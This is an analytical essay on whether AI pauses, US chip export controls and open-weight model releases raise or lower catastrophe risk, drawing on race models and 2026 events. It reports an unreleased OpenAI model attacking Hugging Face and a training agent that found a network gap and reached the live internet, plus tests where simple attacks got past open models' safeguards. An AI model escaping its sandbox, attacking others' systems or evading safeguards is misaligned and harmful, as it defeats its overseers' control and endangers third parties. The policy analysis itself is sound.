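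A lab that starts a year late can also use its extra chips for safety instead of a sprint. It can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan calculated that if a lab spent a year on safety research alone, then followed the original schedule and used all its spare computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent, even if safety research were about 30 percent less productive than originally assumed. But the lab's customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and few companies would choose that while a rival was still selling. Whether an overhang raises risk therefore depends heavily on competition.

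### What a lead is worth in a race

Alexander also described how careful developers could lose their lead in a pause. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would slow them and let the others catch up. A lead is valuable if it lets the leading company take more care, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out when that happens.

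"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

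Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the leader alone slows down and loses half its lead, the risk rises to 70 percent.

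When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. The cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table shows the risk when μ is 1.5, calculated from this formula and the matching ones that Armstrong and colleagues derived for better-informed teams.

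| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More information raises the danger because teams learn when cutting safety will help them win. A team that knows nothing can expect only a small, average improvement in its odds from cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, and it sometimes wins because the others were weak too. Once all capabilities are public, the second team knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and in a close race the leader must give up nearly all of its own to stay ahead. Ignorance is safest in every row, though the rows with lower enmity show that making everything public isn't always worse than letting each team know only its own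 strength.

The model doesn't include calendar time, so it doesn't directly show whether finishing later is safer. A slowdown that affects every team equally would leave their leads unchanged. If the teams agreed to slow down, checking compliance would reveal more about each team's capability, which is a drawback if the agreement then collapses. While the agreement holds, competition no longer determines the teams' safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements of this kind for the most dangerous situations.

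Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, doubted that AI development resembles a normal arms race, because the winner may be the AI itself. In the model, the advantage of beating a rival is *se*, which approaches zero as safety does. Developers who believed that nobody could yet build the technology safely would therefore have little reason to race. Slowing them down depends partly on persuading them of the danger.

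In a newer race model, a policy that slows companies by restricting their resources can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that giving each company more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at a critical market size. Above that size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

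### When faster growth is safer

A long slowdown would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave this argument its most careful form, considering technology as a whole rather than AI alone. Suppose that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A, and write Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. The total hazard is then

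∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA,

which is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Forty years at 0.5 percent a year gives about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Passing through the same stage in twenty years gives about 10 percent. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. If it does become safe, getting there sooner helps. Stopping for good would leave the world with its present dangers, such as nuclear weapons, for ever.

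Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explained why the future might be safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if the parameter γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, exceeds 1. In one simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

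The result requires all technologies to speed up together, so it doesn't cover a slowdown of AI alone. Such a slowdown would delay some useful inventions, since AI contributes to medicine and other fields, but much other research would continue. Some safeguards also improve with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rises in proportion to it, and protective policies reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total hazard is finite and survival is possible, but if faster progress raises k to 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain. AI would be more like this example if laws and institutions mature at a pace that doesn't depend on technology.

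The argument is weakest when the danger comes from developing a technology, such as when the main worry is a new AI model that nobody understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. They let the hazard vary with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. Faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level, so total hazard varies with Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. Doubling the speed doubles the total hazard if ζ is 2, and cuts it by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5. People who fear a sudden jump after a pause implicitly assume that ζ is above 1, but nobody has measured it for AI.

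Faster progress lowers risk in more cases when policy is good. Once society is giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to such sacrifices. This limit is 5 with the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula understates the sacrifice needed for one precaution to cover many dangerous developments at once. They also assume an optimal policy, and say that bad policy can reverse the result.

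Competition is one reason to expect bad policy. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise argues that the Kuznets curve can fail if people don't coordinate or AI systems' values become fixed too early. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper Shulman discussed, still concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive, because some existing technology is already dangerous.

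For AI, the argument counts mainly against very long delays. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting one year lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, so even a small reduction in AI risk would offset it. Waiting a century at that rate would lower the chance of survival by nearly 10 points.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*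 (2026), OpenAI had also judged that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level.

OpenAI used the pause to tighten security, including network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work with an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed a fix and run more security tests, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier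 training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These events are decent evidence that incidents can prompt safety improvements, since OpenAI found a specific fault, stopped, and changed how it trains models. They give less reason to think that a short pause achieves much, because the September fault was in the network restrictions that OpenAI had been strengthening in August. The company may have missed the gap because it rushed, or a more capable agent may have found something that no reasonable check would have caught.

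The pauses provide very little evidence about how slowing down could raise risk. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 4 percent in 11 days, which is too little to create an overhang. OpenAI later said the pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but that doesn't establish whether any rival became less careful. Nobody can observe what the models would have done without the pauses, so whether the pauses raised or lowered AI risk remains a judgment, though the case for repairing a known fault before continuing is strong.

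### Who slows down

A slowdown is unilateral if one company or country holds back alone, coordinated if the main rivals agree to hold back, and enforced if some authority can check and compel them all. It is hardest to agree on whether a long unilateral slowdown would raise or lower risk, because that depends on who slows, how far ahead they are and what their rivals do. A halt of a few weeks by a leader is easier to judge, because it would use up only a small part of the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

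Coordination protects the lead as long as everyone keeps to the agreement. Enforcement makes cheating harder, and an authority that can stop training can also limit how fast it resumes, which weakens the overhang argument. Whether a slowdown raises or lowers risk is therefore least disputed when it is temporary, enforced, and applied to all the leading developers, with safety research continuing throughout and training resuming gradually.

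Belrose opposed a global pause as well. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse that power, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering, but a ban written into law may be harder to end.

An enforced global slowdown is the kind whose effect on risk is easiest to predict, but it is also the hardest to bring about. OpenAI has said it will support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But in September, President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it wanted to keep its lead over China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Belrose thought a global pause highly unlikely and objected to judging a limited pause as if it would lead to a global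 one. Someone can believe that an enforced global slowdown would lower AI risk and still oppose a campaign for it, if the campaign would more likely slow only the most careful developers.

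## Export controls on AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls on AI chips to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get. Supporters hope the controls will slow a rival while American developers carry on, whereas a developer that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. The immediate effect of the controls is easier to measure than that of a pause, because analysts can count the chips that aren't smuggled. The effect on AI risk depends on how China adapts and on what Americans do with a longer lead.

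### Four years of changing rules

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Factories print the fine circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The US government can therefore restrict the chips, the tools for making them, or both, and it started with the tools. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), American officials began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first in 2019.

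On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024.

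In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tight controls, complained that officials never clarified whether American companies still needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese firms operating abroad, as the rule had required (FDD 2026).

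Policy on direct sales also changed direction. In early 2025 the department restricted the H20, one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. By July Nvidia had assurances that it could resume sales, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip from the generation before Nvidia's best. The department formalised that decision on 13 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, and the US government would collect 25 percent of the price.

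Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

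The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the diffusion rule, a year and a half after officials stopped enforcing it. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

### How much computing power China loses

*China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms before the new rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented supply would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. It also estimated that rental could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by that later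 date, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (ABC News, 2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. If 1 million H100s were 30 percent of the total, Chinese firms would have about 3.3 million at the end of 2026. If 2.8 million were a third, they would have 8.4 million a year later. Without rental, they would have 5.6 million at the end of 2027. Their computing power would still grow, but it would reach each level about five months later. The true delay could be quite different, because estimates of China's total vary widely and the calculation assumes that no other supply changes.

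The delay may be longer for the strongest models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained theirs mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Two days after the announcement, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that future versions of the company's Hunyuan model would probably take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Companies have some reason to blame a foreign government for their delays, but bankers, who had no such motive, also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance.

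Chinese factories can't quickly make up the loss. SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity in November, and buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. In June, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the Institute for Progress estimated the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. One reason is that Chinese factories lack EUV machines, so they have to expose each layer of a chip several times with older equipment. Chan (2026), a China specialist, told a House committee in April that this ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

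Smuggling replaces some of the supply that the controls cut off. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace several likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Huawei also used a shell company to illegally obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by the end of 2024, many more than Chinese factories were making for the company.

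American controls explain only part of the gap in computing power. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals.

The best way to isolate a control's effect is to compare firms it hit with similar firms it missed. Such comparisons exist for earlier American controls in many industries. Chinese firms placed on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, went on to produce fewer and weaker patents than they otherwise would have. Chinese firms that lost American suppliers found new Chinese ones, and their existing suppliers from third countries earned more. Controls can therefore weaken the firms they target while bringing business to Chinese firms that might one day replace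 American suppliers. There is much less research on AI chip controls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) noted in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that little evidence exists even on how controls affect targeted firms' finances.

### From chips to AI risk

All this concerns chips. Seven channels connect the controls to the probability of a catastrophe.

| Channel | Effect on AI risk |
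|---|---|
| Chinese developers have less computing power for training | Lowers |
| China develops its own chip industry faster | Raises |
| Chinese developers find more efficient algorithms | Raises |
| Smuggling and rental put chips where regulators can't see them | Raises |
| Hostility makes agreements on AI harder to reach | Raises |
| The United States spends its longer lead on caution | Lowers |
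| The United States spends its longer lead on speed | Raises |

Export controls limit access to computing power, so fewer companies can build the most dangerous models. This effect matters less if China isn't racing, and Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about being first to build an AI that matches people at nearly everything. Export controls may also lead a developer that has fallen behind to take more risks to catch up.

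A larger Chinese chip industry raises risk mainly because the controls would eventually stop working. It would also give Beijing a supply of chips that no foreign government could cut off or monitor. Efficient algorithms have wider consequences, because once somebody publishes a way to train a strong model on fewer chips, anyone can use it, including American companies and people no government is monitoring. Chan described how Chinese developers have concentrated on such methods, largely out of necessity, including building models that use only part of their network for each word and storing numbers with less precision. American companies work on both methods too, so the controls may have brought these advances forward by only a short time.

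Renting out chips is less of a problem than smuggling them, because the owner keeps the chips and can switch them off. Carnegie thought Chinese companies probably preferred data centres in third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders. A policy that moved this business to American data centres might therefore make Chinese AI training easier to monitor.

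The evidence on hostility is mixed. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule was announced, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But President Trump left for talks with President Xi on the day of the announcement, and he had also used technology restrictions before earlier meetings. Controls can give a government something to offer in a negotiation. They can also convince the other side that any agreement about AI is a trick to keep it behind, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

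Two of the seven channels lower risk and five raise it, which gives a weighted prediction of (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43, in the direction of more risk. In the ecologists' simulations, signs predicted from counts were generally reliable only when the weighted prediction was above 0.5. The last two channels are alternatives that depend on how the United States spends its lead. If it spends the lead entirely on caution, four of the remaining six channels raise risk and the weighted prediction is 0.33. If it spends the lead entirely on speed, five of the six raise risk and the weighted prediction is 0.67.

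Whether the controls raise or lower risk overall depends on the sizes of the effects, so the larger number of channels that raise risk does not show that the controls probably raise it. Three of those channels are ways in which China adapts to the loss of computing power, which is the most direct effect of the controls. Counting these three as one leaves two channels that lower risk and three that raise it, for a weight of only 0.2. The most contested effect size is how much the controls speed up China's own chip industry.

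### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. The August 2025 Brookings commentary predicted that scarcity would lead China to invest more in its own chips, since Huawei and others would have a larger market to themselves. It also predicted that American leadership would suffer. The figures since then seem to support this argument. Chinese companies supplied less than 10 percent of the country's AI chips in 2020 and 41 percent in 2025, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a projection of 50 percent for 2026.

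However, domestic chips can gain market share without any increase in their production. If a country uses 10 domestic chips and 90 foreign ones, and a ban reduces the foreign ones to 15, the domestic share rises from 10 to 40 percent. Chinese production has grown, with Huawei planning to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026 and its rival Cambricon planning 500,000. But part of the rise in market share happened because Nvidia could no longer sell some of its chips, and some of Huawei's chips contained parts from TSMC.

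Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. FDD (2025) pointed out that Beijing had been investing heavily in chips since 2014. The controls therefore didn't create the policy, but they may still have strengthened it. Chan traced China's efforts back decades, but thought that two waves of American restrictions, on Huawei during Trump's first term and on AI chips from 2022, had greatly accelerated them.

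Banning chip sales gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but banning tool sales makes those customers harder to serve, which helps the case for the controls. The AI Frontiers commentary argued that if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019, it would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. If that is right, the combined controls have left China's chip industry smaller than it would have been without them. A critic can consistently oppose the chip bans and support the tool restrictions.

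Beijing's response to Washington's offer to sell the H200 suggests that China's drive for self-sufficiency is not mainly a reaction to scarcity. Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip unless they really needed it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on 22 April that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because the central government would not let companies buy them. By November Beijing was withholding approval for a shipment of about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia itself stopped shipping H200s to China after its chief executive briefly lost his job in a scandal over chips reaching the country.

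This is strong evidence against the critics' proposal to sell China good chips so that it stays dependent, but weaker evidence against their claim that the controls backfired. Years of controls may have convinced Beijing that American supply is unreliable, and a new licence doesn't undo that belief. Imposing controls in 2022 could therefore have backfired even though lifting them in 2026 would bring little benefit.

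Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argued from the refusal of the H200s that China is not sprinting towards the most powerful AI, because a country that was would not turn down the better chip. However, Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia at the time, so they gave up less by refusing imports than it seems. Whether China keeps refusing the chips will be a better test now that the November rule restricts rental.

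Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, helps show how large the backfire effect would have to be. The research firm compared all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms could use, including rented capacity, under two policies. One would let China rent through large American cloud companies, and the other would impose tight, well-enforced controls. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030 under each policy.

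| US policy | Chinese chip production expands slowly | Chinese chip production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose the backfire argument is entirely correct, so that tight controls cause the quick expansion of Chinese factories and looser controls lead to the slow one. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, so the backfire cancels the benefit of tight controls by that year but doesn't reverse it. If policy has only a modest effect on Chinese factories, tight controls leave a much larger advantage than looser ones. In 2027, tight controls clearly widen the advantage, to about 12 times, compared with a peak of 7 times under the looser policy, because new factories would hardly have had time to affect it.

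The effect could change sign after 2030, because the factories China builds during a shortage would remain after it ended. These scenarios come from one firm and concern a ratio of computing power. Inferring the effect on AI risk from that ratio takes several more uncertain steps.

### How the forecasts turned out

The record from 2022 contains more aims than forecasts. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead but did not predict how large it would be by a given date. The controls still rested on a prediction that restricting chips would hold back Chinese models, and that prediction did poorly for the first few years. In July 2025 the AI Frontiers commentary judged that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models' quality and that they had been much leakier than most observers expected.

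It also considered whether the gap would grow over the next year or two, as American companies built larger clusters of chips, but its assessment was that the gap had recently been narrowing. In July 2026, Graylin and Rosenwasser still believed the gap had narrowed under the controls. Chan estimated it at several months or more in April. After the November rule, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months. The controls have therefore not opened a gap of years, but Chinese developers have not caught up.

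Critics correctly predicted that Chinese developers would become more efficient, but wrongly concluded that chips would stop mattering. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that such efficiency gains had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. Its main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent had run on H20s, chips that the US still allowed to be exported to China at the time. Two years later, Tencent expected the loss of advanced chips to delay the next Hunyuan models.

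After DeepSeek's cheap and capable models caused a shock in early 2025, a Brookings commentary suggested that the controls could in some respects have the opposite of their intended effect. Allen answered in testimony to Congress that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model using 2,788,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which are American chips. The critics had a point that pressure can lead to ingenuity. But the episode couldn't show how well DeepSeek would have done without American hardware, and DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

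Forecasts of chip production were more precise. In 2025 Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Domestic companies went on to supply 41 percent of the Chinese market, with Huawei accounting for about half of that share, while Nvidia supplied 55 percent. If those shares count chips, Huawei sold about three chips for every eight that Nvidia sold. If Huawei sold 200,000, Nvidia would have sold only about 540,000, compared with the roughly 1 million it legally delivered in 2024. Lutnick's figure was therefore probably too low, unless Huawei was selling a lot of older stock.

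The broader expectation that China would remain short of chips has held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) predicted that the shortage would get worse as demand for AI grew, and by November 2026 companies were waiting more than a year for domestic chips. CFR also forecast that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, but this can't be tested because the chips never arrived.

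Critics' claims had the same problem. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, warned in May that cutting American companies off from the Chinese market would harm both national security and the economy. Some of its objections were to limits that the diffusion rule would have placed on 120 countries, but the government dropped the rule days later. Critics were right about at least the commercial cost, since Nvidia lost much of the Chinese market. They also expected Chinese chips to spread abroad, but in mid-2025 the only known example was a plan for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government withdrew.

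Both sides predicted fairly well what would happen to the supply of chips, but less well what would happen to the models. None of these forecasts covered the probability of a catastrophe, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of anyone's ability to judge whether the controls raise or lower AI risk.

### How soon superintelligence might arrive

If the controls work best in the first few years and may backfire later, their value depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts two cases, one in which transformative AI arrives within two or three years and one in which it takes a decade or more. In the second case, China may have its own advanced chips by then.

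Sullivan and Tal Feldman centred their January 2026 argument in *Foreign Affairs* on timing. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence was achievable, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly, and the United States should tighten controls at every stage of chip production "to the limits of enforceability."

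A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepted that timing was crucial but recommended the opposite. It argued that progress from larger models and more computing power seemed to have stalled. Future gains would come from useful applications, and Chinese companies were already producing comparable coding models on domestic chips. Strict controls would then mostly give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

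A little algebra shows how much depends on the forecast. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives while the controls are still widening the American lead. Let *G* be the benefit of the controls in that case, and *L* the harm they do if it arrives later, after they have strengthened China's chip industry. Tight controls have a positive expected value if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

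*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the benefit and the harm are equally large, *p* has to be above 50 percent for the controls to do more good than harm. If the benefit is three times as large as the harm, anything above 25 percent is enough. Two people who both put *p* at 30 percent can therefore disagree about the controls because they disagree about the relative size of the benefit and the harm. It also isn't enough for opponents to argue that superintelligence is probably not imminent. They need to be quite sure that it isn't if being ahead at the decisive moment matters as much as Sullivan and Feldman believe.

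The plateau, if there was one, did not last through 2026. In June the Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. By August OpenAI had judged its Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk. In December Rhodium described the whole dispute over chip controls as being about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It thought that models which build their successors without human help were not yet possible but might be close. Even the Commerce Department's export control bureau referred to "super intelligence" chips in its press release on the November rule (BIS, 2026).

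These events remove the main premise of the February commentary, and they should raise most people's estimate of *p*. They don't settle whether the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive lead. Rhodium described two camps on this question. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think America has only a short time to use its advantage in computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improving AI as another step in normal development, and think tighter controls would only hasten China's independence.

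A high value of *p* also does not make *G* a benefit as far as AI risk is concerned. Sullivan and Feldman were mainly concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China, but anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe must also ask whether that lead makes one less likely. Rhodium reported the best argument that it does. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept slowing down only if China slows down too. In the race models, too, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions and still win.

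A leader may not use its advantage to take more precautions. If American developers use a larger advantage in computing power to automate AI research sooner, tight controls could bring the dangerous period forward and leave less time for safety work, which would make *G* negative. This would matter more the closer superintelligence is. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and President Trump has refused to slow American development. No export rule since October 2022 requires American companies to spend any of the time gained on safety.

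## Releasing model weights openly

A trained language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control, so customers can send requests but don't get a copy. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it.

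The immediate effect of a release is that more people have the model and its developer no longer controls it. People have argued for a decade about whether this raises or lowers AI risk, but they have only recently been able to measure parts of the answer.

### What a developer gives up

People who download a model can keep their data private, adapt the model to a specialized task, and count on a version that nobody can alter or withdraw. Researchers can examine how it works internally, which some safety research requires. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban abusive users, repair weak safeguards or take the model back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, stresses that the developer loses these options permanently.

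Few safeguards still work once someone has downloaded a model's weights. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, screened risky requests to its GLM-5.3 model, monitored the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, and people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but government testers at AISI also found that the safeguards on two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did little to hinder their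 tests.

Nobody can recall released weights, so releasing a harmful model by mistake does more damage than it otherwise would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release will do either 10 units of good or 20 units of harm each month, and that everyone can tell which after one month. If the developer could recall the model, a mistake would do 20 units of harm. Over two years, the release would have a positive expected value as long as its chance of being beneficial was above 8 percent. Without a recall, a mistake does 480 units of harm, and the chance has to be above 67 percent. A developer therefore needs more confidence before releasing a model, but knowing that the release is irreversible doesn't help predict whether this particular model will be beneficial.

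The irreversibility of a release also protects its benefits. A hospital that builds its software on a downloaded model can keep using it even if the supplier raises the price or shuts down, and a government that wants to control who may use AI can't easily take the model away from people who already have it.

### Short-run and long-run effects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed openness before any of these models existed, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He judged its short-run effects mostly beneficial in expectation but its longer-run effects complex. He added that the long-run verdict may depend on whether one wants to benefit people alive today or gives equal weight to future generations. He thought it plausible that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals would be good by either standard. Openness about source code, science and possibly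 capability worried him more, because it could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that took time or limited performance.

Publishing weights shares a capability, so his worry applies to it. A release starts to affect AI risk within days, through misuse, defensive use, and safety research by outsiders. Over months or years, it also affects risk by helping rivals catch up, putting pressure on closed developers, and making power over AI less concentrated.

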